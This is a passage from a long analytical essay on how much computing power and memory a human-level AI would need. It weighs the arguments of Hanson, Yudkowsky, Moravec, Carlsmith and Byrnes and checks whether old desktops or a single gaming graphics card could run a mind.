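Robin Hanson's argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post in which Hanson summed up his side after the two debated in person in 2011. He thought the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are, where "architecture" means the general design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows. If a few such insights could turn a weak program into a strong one, hardware would matter much less.

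Hanson thought powerful insights of this kind were rare. He wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose success he credited to a combination of many small contributions. He also cited the common opinion among older AI researchers that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. As an economist, he added that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements, and that broadly useful ideas usually need many smaller ones to support them.

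In 2008 Hanson had illustrated this with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing in 1962, and six years later his team demonstrated working versions of hypertext and video conferencing, but the team never became dramatically more productive than anyone else. Hanson doubted that showing Engelbart modern tools would have helped much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. If minds are like that, McCarthy's "if only we knew how to program them" covers an enormous amount of know-how, most of which people would have to acquire by building things.

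Hanson also thought AI would need a great deal of knowledge. He took this view from Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, an early-1980s program that modified its own rules. Lenat's work on Eurisko convinced him that AI's main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He then started Cyc, the collection of common-sense facts that Yudkowsky dismissed. Hanson expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power, and only slightly to architecture. He still held a similar view in 2019, when AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, summarised his opinion that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general.

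Hanson's argument weakens the small-computer claim more on memory than on speed. Looking up a stored fact takes little computation, so a mind that consists mostly of content might run on a slow processor. But the content has to fit in memory, which was Byrnes's objection to the 286. The system also has to acquire that content, either from people typing it in, as with Cyc, or from training on data.

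Cyc was weak evidence for the theory. Hanson conceded in 2011 that it still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. But if format matters that much, so does architecture. The phrase about old methods also relies partly on hindsight, since researchers in 1990 had many old methods to choose from, and faster machines helped some far more than others. Even so, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of both men's predictions, judged Hanson right about the importance of hardware.

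### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that counting the brain's operations cannot predict when AI will arrive. The essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec, speaking in 1988, forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. He says that only the first follows a steady trend, and that "we know almost nothing" about the third.

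He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum. Similarly, nobody can use a reliable graph of computer speed to predict when AI will arrive without knowing what speed AI needs.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky was also more confident than before that a mind could run on less computing than a brain uses, provided its builders really knew what they were doing. One reason was that a machine doing 1,000 steps in sequence can imitate 1,000 processors that each do one step at the same time, but the reverse is often impossible, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. This is true of computation in general, but it doesn't establish how much of the brain's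 work would benefit from faster sequential steps. Detecting edges all over an image, for example, is naturally parallel.

Several readers complained that the real Moravec had made no such forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, traced the forecast to a passage about hardware prices. Moravec had written that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a machine powerful enough for a humanlike mind would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pointed out that Moravec had predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028, in a heading in his 1988 book. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, took the 1998 paper to mean that serious research could begin only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument after ten more years.

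Carl Shulman, a researcher who had contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, defended the use of hardware in forecasting. He wrote that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few, and that hardware accounted for more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit. He concluded that forecasters should consider computing, labour and time together, but give computing the most attention. He thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He admitted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts and that the slowdown in hardware progress had surprised him. But he said an AI boom that used enormous amounts of computing was under way, at roughly the scale Moravec had pointed to.

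Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, doubted that hardware could matter so much. She asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program built on hand-written rules, could compete with the language model GPT-3 if it had a large enough computer. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. In his rough model, each algorithm improves with more computing power within a certain range, and beyond that range the gains stop. Old and new algorithms perform similarly on small machines, and the main advantage of the new algorithms is that they can use large machines.

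If Xu is right, Kosoy's chatbot would fail on any computer, and modern methods would still be little help to someone with a desktop from 1996. Shulman also said that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware, though another commenter, Charlie Steiner, disputed this for chess. Xu's and Shulman's arguments don't rule out a good algorithm for small machines, because researchers had little reason to look for one while their computers kept getting faster.

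### Moravec's dates in December 2026

In 1998, Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for a human mind in about ten years. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the supercomputer Roadrunner reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in May 2008, which is more than fifty times Moravec's estimate for the brain, using Grace's conversion to FLOP/s. Human-level AI did not follow, but Moravec had not predicted that it would. He thought nobody would dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to producing one artificial person when there were already so many real people.

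Moravec also predicted that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030. By 2009 he was more cautious and, according to Grace, thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. In 2015, however, she found that prices were still close to his original trend. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, does nearly three times as many operations per second as his estimate requires. His prediction therefore came true early if graphics cards count, though an ordinary desktop processor still falls far short.

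The forecast has done worse on memory. Moravec expected a megabyte for every MIPS, which would give a home computer as fast as the brain about 100 million megabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24,000, about one four-thousandth of that. If he was right that each synapse stores about a byte, home computers now match the brain's speed but have only a tiny fraction of its memory.

It is too early to judge Moravec's forecast for human skills. He compared improving computers to a flood rising over a landscape, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century, or by about 2048. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, as he would have expected. People were surprised, though, that computers learned to hold a conversation well before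 robots matched human dexterity.

Moravec's timing has held up better than his reason for it. He tied AI to the $1,000 computer because he assumed that nobody would spend a fortune on the hardware for one artificial mind. Companies proved willing to spend billions on training a single system because they can sell its work to millions of people. He had partly foreseen this, expecting large computers at the factory to do the learning and the maker to copy the results into many cheaper robots. He guessed that the factory computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots. A large AI data centre in 2026 is at least 100,000 times as powerful as a home computer with an RTX 4090.

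## The view that one modern graphics card would be enough

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Later writers have instead counted the signals that pass between neurons, and some of them arrive at nearly the same number. These writers take a position between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's. They think a mind as capable as a human's needs about as much computing as a brain does, but that this is far less than brain emulation requires, and that a gaming PC may already provide it.

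### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough study of the question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2020) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do.

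Carlsmith's "mechanistic" method estimates the computing power needed to model what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each receives a spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. In a simple model, adding each spike's effect to the receiving neuron takes one FLOP. He allowed up to a hundred FLOPs per spike to cover learning and other complications, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

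In the "functional" method, which Moravec used, the researcher finds a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, then scales up the computation it uses to the whole brain. Carlsmith tried this with image-recognition networks and the visual cortex and got 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gave the result little weight because nobody knows how much of the visual cortex's work these networks do.

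The "limit" method is based on the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Several of the experts thought that matching the brain would take less than one FLOP per erased bit, probably much less.

The "communication" method compares how fast brains and chips move information. The Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain, according to rough figures that Carlsmith had not checked. This weakly suggests that the brain does no more computing than the chip.

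Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. An RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³, so about twelve would supply 10¹⁵. But he warned against drawing conclusions about particular machines from his numbers, because he had assumed that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough. He calculated that if each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

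Carlsmith's range lies below the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network, although both estimates are made at the level of single synapses. His is lower mainly because he counts computation only when a spike arrives, whereas their emulation updates every synapse a thousand times a second. He admitted that a lot depends on this choice. With one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, his estimate would have started at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

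Neuroscience cannot yet settle such choices. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith noticed that some of his experts start from a simple model and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that any simplification is safe. He found the reasons for lower estimates stronger, but thought the experts he had reached might lean that way.

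### Byrnes's count

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate at each step. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher number doesn't account for the many neurons that have far fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also thinks the evidence favours one spike every ten seconds over one a second. To be safe, he keeps a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. At one FLOP each, the whole brain would need at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what the RTX 4090 can do.

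One FLOP per spike is the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and Byrnes suspects that even this may be more than is needed. He cites a model of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. In a simplified version, the synapses on a branch sit in clusters of ten. If all ten in a cluster receive spikes at the same moment, the branch produces a spike of its own. A program could reproduce this with an AND within each cluster and an OR between clusters. These operations are much less work for a chip than arithmetic on decimal numbers. Byrnes strongly suspects that dendrites do other things as well, so he treats the model only as suggestive.

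A computer engineer who designs chips for running neural networks rejected this in the comments. In his view, each synapse multiplies the incoming spike by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running total. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all updated 1,000 times a second, and got 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or about 800 RTX 4090s. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The engineer's figure is much higher than Byrnes's mostly because he updates every synapse every millisecond, including the great majority that have received no spike.

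Byrnes relies less than Yudkowsky did on the brain being badly designed. He guesses that leaving out functions an AI doesn't need, such as smell, would cut the computing needed by about half. He thinks a larger reduction is possible, though uncertain, because people started doing science too recently for the brain to have evolved for it. But when someone proposes a cleverer structure for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does it better. He also rejects the opposite view, that evolution filled the brain with so much finely tuned machinery that programmers will do worse for a long time. He expects the big reduction to come from not simulating neurons.

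### Calculators and game consoles

A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes its processor a few clock cycles. It can also multiply them by simulating the chip of a pocket calculator, tracking the state of thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower.

Byrnes compares simulating neurons to simulating a calculator's transistors in order to do arithmetic. He thinks a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a silicon chip, and he guesses that this would need a hundredth of the computing that simulating the neurons would, though he acknowledges that he gives no justification for the figure. Carlsmith had earlier made a similar comparison using the V100 chip. Someone who didn't know how a V100 works and assumed one FLOP per transistor per clock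 tick would estimate its speed at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do.

In December 2025 Byrnes added another example, from a 2011 *Ars Technica* article about the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted to imitate the console perfectly struggled to make his emulator run at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Yet people in the 1990s had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs, using emulators that were good enough to play, though they needed patches for particular games and did not get every pixel right. Another program simulated old games transistor by transistor, and in 2011 the fastest PC available could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

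The two PCs differ in clock speed by a factor of 120. This is close to Byrnes's guess of 100, but only by coincidence, and nobody knows the brain as well as those programmers knew the console. Applying the factor of 100 may also count some of the same saving twice, because the estimate of one FLOP per spike already leaves out nearly everything that happens inside a neuron. In that respect, the estimate is more like the good-enough emulator than the transistor simulation.

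If the whole factor does apply, it would reduce the brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to between 10¹¹ and 10¹², which is only 2 to 20 times the speed of a 2008 desktop. Byrnes does not go that far. He calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound and stops there, because he is interested in gaming PCs rather than older machines. Even so, on his view arithmetic speed is no longer a decisive objection to Yudkowsky's claim about a 2008 desktop. Memory is a bigger obstacle to that claim.

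### How much a person knows

A graphics card has far too little memory for a mind if each synapse requires a byte, as Moravec assumed. Byrnes, however, argued in 2023 that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes.

He based this on a comparison between people and the language model GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 GB, and that it held a hundred times as much information as any one person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. One person's knowledge of these things would then take up about 1 GB. Such knowledge occupies perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that someone would fill 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too much.

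This means that the brain uses about a thousand synapses for every bit it knows. Byrnes attributes this to synapses doing calculations as well as storing information. A computer can keep one copy of a fact and use it in a thousand calculations, but a brain may need a separate synapse for each calculation. For example, the visual cortex has to recognise edges in every part of the visual field, and each small patch of cortex apparently learns to do this separately. An image-recognition program learns to detect edges once and applies the result across the whole image.

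One commenter objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes what Byrnes needs to prove, namely that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires. Another brought up Kim Peek, an American who was said to know about 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes later calculated that the text of those books would compress to about 3 GB, which is more than his estimate had allowed for everything a person knows of that kind. In June 2024 he called his figure of 10 GB shaky and said he was more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 GB.

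He added that the change made little difference to his conclusion, because he had allowed a wide margin. But it matters for a single graphics card, because the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory can hold 10 GB but not 100 GB. An owner could buy five cards, or keep most of the knowledge in the PC's ordinary memory. The card can read its own memory at about 1,000 GB per second, fast enough to go through 10 GB a hundred times a second. It can read the PC's memory at only about 32 GB per second, so going through 100 GB would take three seconds.

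Whether three seconds is too slow depends on how much of its knowledge a mind uses at once. Byrnes thinks people use very little. He imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking whether it reminds him of anything. Bob can't think of anything until she mentions the silly drawing she made of him at school, and then he sees the resemblance immediately. If his brain had searched everything he knew several times a second, he would not have needed the hint. So most of a person's knowledge seems to stay unused until some active thought points to it. A program that worked the same way could leave most of its 100 GB in slower memory. This is a reasonable guess, but the claim about a single card depends on it much more at 100 GB than at 10 GB.

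### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, read a draft and disagreed about memory. He had estimated that *training* a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory needed, not the arithmetic. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell accepted that what a brain knows could be compressed, but thought that using the compressed knowledge would take far more computation.

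Programmers often have to choose between storing a large table of ready-made answers, which takes up a lot of space but is quick to use, and storing a compact formula, which takes up almost no space but has to be worked through every time. On Cannell's view, the brain's 100 trillion synapses correspond to the large table.

A commenter applied the same objection to running a finished mind. Graphics chips reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers and can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A brain uses only a few scattered connections at a time. If the chip has to fetch about one byte for every operation, it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would then require reading 10¹⁴ bytes a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can manage, so one mind would need a hundred cards. The penalty is smaller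 when many identical copies run together, because the chip can fetch a number once and use it for all of them.

Byrnes replied that if the brain's huge number of synapses saved computation, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimated that, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain, the tenth that handles language and general concepts does about 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. Running GPT-3 once forwards and once backwards takes about 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as many. The commenter put GPT-3's figure a little higher and thought the two were equal within the uncertainty, but pointed out that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth of the data. In his view, the extra synapses are worth having because they let a person learn from less experience.

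This moves the disagreement from running a mind to teaching it, which only partly helps Byrnes's case, because he thinks a real human-level AI must keep learning while it works. In his 2024 corrections he conceded that he had confused how much a brain knows with how much it can store. A learner may need to keep track of a vast number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence for one builds up. He guessed that these matter for less than 1% of the brain's activity and that a running AI could mostly ignore them. But an AI that keeps learning has to store them, and nobody knows how much space they take up.

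### The forecasters' figure and Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes's estimate was well below what users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected. When he wrote, the median answer from 108 users was that an AI equal to humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, or about the computing power of 3,600 RTX 4090s.

Byrnes could find only one specific argument for such high numbers in the discussion there. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, expected evolution to have brought the brain within a factor of about a hundred of the physical limit on computing with a given amount of energy. Byrnes answered that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a signal, without computing anything. Carlsmith's figures support him. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

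The forecasters may also have been answering a different question from Byrnes. He wanted an AI that could invent new science as well as von Neumann, and he was confident this would take important new ideas. The Metaculus test was much easier, and he thought a very large language model might pass it by brute force. The first AI to pass that test could therefore need a bigger computer than the AI Byrnes had in mind.

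Byrnes was 75% confident that a top gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and 85% confident that a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 would be enough to run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Allowing ten more years of hardware progress and a fivefold slowdown raises his confidence by only ten percentage points, so he evidently worries less about being off by a factor of five or ten than about being completely wrong.

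He thought that if he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason was that AI researchers were missing an important principle that the brain uses. They might reach human-level AI without it by building enormous computers, and still not find it several years later. This is a less hopeful version of McCarthy's idea of missing mechanisms. The second most likely reason was an error he had not thought of. The third was that he was confused about memory and that AI would need 10 to 100 terabytes, which would take 400 to 4,000 cards.

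Byrnes thinks it unlikely that people will find an algorithm in which only a small part is needed and go on running the rest. Something like this happened with attention, the method by which a language model relates each word to the others. Researchers used attention together with other components for some time before a 2017 paper showed that they could drop those components. Byrnes expects that if people had three years to work on a human-level AI, someone would find the part that mattered.

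### Why Byrnes does not mean language models

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, later made the bolder guess that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. This guess does not apply to language models, which he thinks are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never reach superhuman AI, however much people enlarge or adapt them.

Byrnes's model for the right kind of algorithm is the cortex. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building it fit into the human genome, which is small. With this one design, people have invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. He concludes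 that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it. He tends to say that it will probably take another 5 to 25 years.

Language models, by contrast, get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks this makes them capable quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. He gives the example of children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on data without grammatical language would not do that. He also pointed out that no AI in 2025 could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

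A commenter replied that a new kind of algorithm would not arrive in its most efficient form. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and people would run them on the data centres they had built for language models. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster would train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. This is compatible with Byrnes's estimate of how much computing a mind needs after several years of improvement, but it contradicts his expectation that the improvement would take very little work.

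Byrnes returned to this in a July 2026 note that refers to his February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He finds it somewhat misleading to say, as many people do, that a long series of improvements has made language models orders of magnitude more efficient. To the extent that this is true, he thinks it results from the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, and that a brain-like algorithm would not need such a series.

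The ceiling Byrnes described looks too low in December 2026. Language models with further training now prove theorems that no person had proved. This is evidence that imitation was a good starting point for going beyond human knowledge, at least in a subject where a computer can check the answers. Byrnes had considered training on checkable answers and still did not expect it to lead to superhuman AI in general, so success in mathematics does not refute him. Even if language models do become superhuman in general on enormous computers, his estimate for a brain-like algorithm will remain untested until somebody finds one.

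## Did evolution leave the brain with wasteful algorithms?

Byrnes estimates that the brain does at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what a gaming graphics card can do. A home computer from 1996 is hundreds of thousands of times slower. Anyone who thinks it could run a mind has to believe that nearly all of the brain's computation is unnecessary. The usual reasons for believing this are that neurons are slow and that natural selection is a poor designer.

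### Slow neurons and blind selection

A year before his comment about desktops, Yudkowsky (2007) explained in *Cached Thoughts* why the slowness of neurons should matter. Most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second, and he put the maximum at about 200. A person can recognise a face in under a second, so the brain must do it in at most about 100 successive steps. This limit, called the hundred-step rule, still allows any number of neurons to work at the same time.

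Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine writing programs for a hundred billion processors that each ran at 100 steps a second. The programmer would rely heavily on caching, which means storing the result of a calculation and looking it up the next time, as adults do with 7 × 8. Yudkowsky considered it a good guess that most human thought consists of such lookups.

The rule limits the brain less than it seems to, because the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. The University of Hong Kong's philosophy department gives the example of pressing "print", which is one step for the user and many for the computer. A neuron can add up thousands of incoming signals before it fires, and a simple processor would need thousands of instructions to do the same. People can also think for longer than a second, and an hour has room for 360,000 steps in sequence.

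Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that thought is parallel at the lower levels but serial in its overall flow. A reader who had studied neurons disagreed in a reply on the SL4 mailing list. He thought cognition is parallel at every level apart from a few bottlenecks such as speech, and that some neurons can fire about 1,000 times a second.

The other reason is that natural selection keeps small changes that help immediately and cannot scrap a design and start again. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down into the chest and back up the neck, a detour of several metres, because it follows a route inherited from ancestors that had no neck. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy lists further constraints that human designers mostly escape. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on little energy, grow and maintain itself, and develop from instructions that fit in the genome.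 Carlsmith thought a designer without these constraints might find much of the brain's work easy to do on a computer, but he did not estimate how much computing this would save.

Science is also too recent for natural selection to have favoured people who were good at it. Paul Christiano made this point in a 2018 interview, which *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes. A brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" is enough to play chess much better than a human, although people used to think that chess drew on all of a person's intelligence. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both.

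Byrnes roughly checked the insect comparison. He guessed that a neural network with fewer than 50 million weights can play superhuman chess, whereas a honey bee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. So the network has about a twentieth as many weights as the bee has synapses. But networks of this type use most weights once for each of the 64 squares, so a network with 50 million weights needs about 6 billion FLOP to evaluate one position. If Byrnes's figures for human synapses also apply to bees (one spike every ten seconds and one FLOP per spike), a bee's brain does about 100 million FLOP per second. It would need about a minute to match the network's computation for one position, and the program evaluates many positions before each move. Christiano's comparison is therefore sound for size but doubtful for computation, at least for this kind of chess program.

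His speculation about crows also would not reduce the computing needed by enough for the small machines. Crows and their relatives have one to two billion neurons and people have about 86 billion, so a crow-sized mind would need roughly a fortieth to a ninetieth of the computing that a human-sized one would.

### How much waste the small machines require

The waste required is the brain's computing speed divided by the machine's. For the brain, the table uses Byrnes's upper figure and Carlsmith's central figure, which is ten times higher. Moravec's 2009 figure for a home computer, quoted by Grace, was about 10,000 MIPS, or roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The Core i7 was a faster model from the same period. The last column compares each machine's memory with the 10 GB that Byrnes first estimated for everything an adult knows.

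| Machine | Operations per second | Waste required if the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Waste required if it does 10¹⁵ | Memory needed for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core i7 desktop, 2008 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5 times as much |
| Ordinary desktop, 2008 | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5 times as much |
| Pentium desktop, 1996 | 4 × 10⁸ | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 300 times as much |
| Intel 286, 1982 | 2 × 10⁶ | 50 million | 500 million | 600 times as much |

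If all neurons did equal work, a factor of 10,000 would mean that 8.6 million neurons could do everything the whole brain does. That is slightly fewer than a mouse has in its cortex. The equivalent number is about 340,000 neurons for the 1996 desktop, a third as many as a bee's brain has, and about 1,700 for the 286.

Savings this large have to apply to almost everything the brain does. If programmers could do 99% of its work without any computation but could not improve on the remaining 1%, they would reduce the total by a factor of only 100. For the ordinary 2008 desktop to be enough, no more than one operation in 10,000 can be indispensable. Removing waste from one part of the brain therefore helps little, however bad the waste is. Byrnes, for instance, thinks that the whole cerebellum, which contains half of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals. If he is right,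 a designer with fast signals could leave it out, but this would at most halve the total.

Byrnes guesses that dropping the cerebellum would cut the computation by a factor of two at most, and that dropping smell and other irrelevant functions would cut it by about another two. Writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons would, by the same guesses, save perhaps a factor of 100. If none of these savings overlap, they multiply to 400. That is within a factor of five of the reduction required for the Core i7, but it leaves the 1996 desktop about 600 times too slow and the 286 more than 100,000 times too slow.

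The brain can be millions of times less efficient than a computer. A person might take ten seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers mentally. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain does 10¹⁵ operations in that time, while a chip needs only one. Even if only a thousandth of the brain is working on the sum, it uses a trillion times as many operations as the chip. So a factor of 50 million is not by itself large enough to rule out the 286. But computers have special circuits for arithmetic that people lack, and it would be surprising if all thought were this wasteful.

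Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. They ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to deal with 10 bits per second. The ratio between the two rates, a hundred million, is about as large as the inefficiency that the 286 claim requires, but it does not measure waste, because a small output can take a lot of computation to produce. A mathematician might need a full year of work to establish that a conjecture is true, even though the answer is only one bit.

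Differences between people are a little more informative. A commenter on Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argued that John von Neumann had shown that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive on the same energy. Cannell denied that von Neumann was that much more productive. Even if the commenter is right, producing work worth a hundred times as much does not necessarily mean doing the same work with a hundredth of the computation.

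### When slow neurons waste operations

When one fast processor imitates many slow ones, the total number of operations stays the same, so parallelism alone doesn't make the brain wasteful. Slow neurons cause waste only where another method could reach the same result with fewer operations but would take more sequential steps than a brain has time for.

A parallel machine can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by comparing all the names at once, which takes a million operations. A program that keeps halving the list needs only 20, or 50,000 times fewer. Slow neurons could use this method too, because 20 steps fit easily within the hundred-step limit. The limit matters for problems like predicting a comet's path over a century, which takes thousands of small calculations that each start from the result of the one before. A brain cannot do that in a second, so it has to approximate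 or remember the answer.

Nobody knows how much of thinking resembles the comet problem. AI research gives a hint, because programmers have had fast chips for decades and could have chosen methods with long sequences of steps. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a language model takes about 20 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and in that time it does about 200 large matrix multiplications in succession. If each multiplication counts as one step, that is about as many steps as the hundred-step rule allows a brain for one quick operation. This suggests that long sequences are not much of an advantage, but the evidence is weak because the designers worked with graphics chips, which favor parallel methods, and because they partly make up for the short sequences by letting a model write thousands of tokens before it answers.

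Yudkowsky's guess about lookups is mostly a reason to think that the brain wastes *memory*. Programmers store results because looking one up takes less work than calculating it again. A program that replaced the brain's stored answers with calculation would need less memory but more operations. That might suit a machine with a fast processor and little memory, but the 1996 desktop has far less processing power and memory than the brain.

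### Checking the 286

The 286 falls further short than the desktops in both speed and memory. A program that skips most of the pixels can work out a ball's path from three images, which take about 0.2 seconds to process, so a skilled programmer could perhaps make the chip catch a ball against a plain background. The chip would still be far from human vision. The eye already saves work in a similar way, since it sees sharply only in a small area at the centre and moves to whatever is interesting. Moravec estimated the retina's processing alone at 1,000 MIPS, about 400 to 800 times the speed of a 286, and that excludes everything the brain does with the retina's output.

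A mind that only reads and writes text would avoid this problem but not the memory limit. If an adult knows 10 GB, the 286's maximum of 16 MB holds about one part in 600 of that, or one part in 6,000 if the figure is Byrnes's later limit of 100 GB. *Is there a compute efficient algorithm for agency* argues more generally that knowledge of this kind does not compress well, because a program that discards what it knows about whiskers, fur, legs and tails can no longer recognise cats. A commenter objected that a whole field of research studies how to compress trained models. But Byrnes's figures are already for compressed knowledge, so it would have to be compressed hundreds of times further to fit on a 286.

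A faster chip could not calculate everything it had no room to store. A program might store the laws of mechanics and derive the behaviour of levers from them, but it could not derive the French word for "bridge" or the location of a city from general principles. A mind running on a 286 might be good at mathematics, but it could not know as much as an educated adult. Whether it would count as human-level then depends on whether it can consult a library, which Yudkowsky did not specify.

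### Comparing nerve tissue with programs that do its job

The best test of the brain's efficiency would compare part of the brain with a program that already does that part's whole job, and the retina is the closest example. Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes from counting synapses, and by Carlsmith's figures the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina. The retina's share of the computing would then be 10⁸ to 10⁹ FLOP/s. Moravec's vision programs would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to do the retina's job, so by these estimates a program needs at least as much computing as the retina does.

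Moravec counted only edge and motion detection. Neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear, so a complete program would need more computation than he thought. Carlsmith also looked at neural networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells, which would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if scaled up to a whole retina. That is as much as Byrnes allows for the entire brain, though Carlsmith suspected that such networks are much larger than necessary. Still, nothing about the retina suggests that it uses 10,000 times more computation than it needs.

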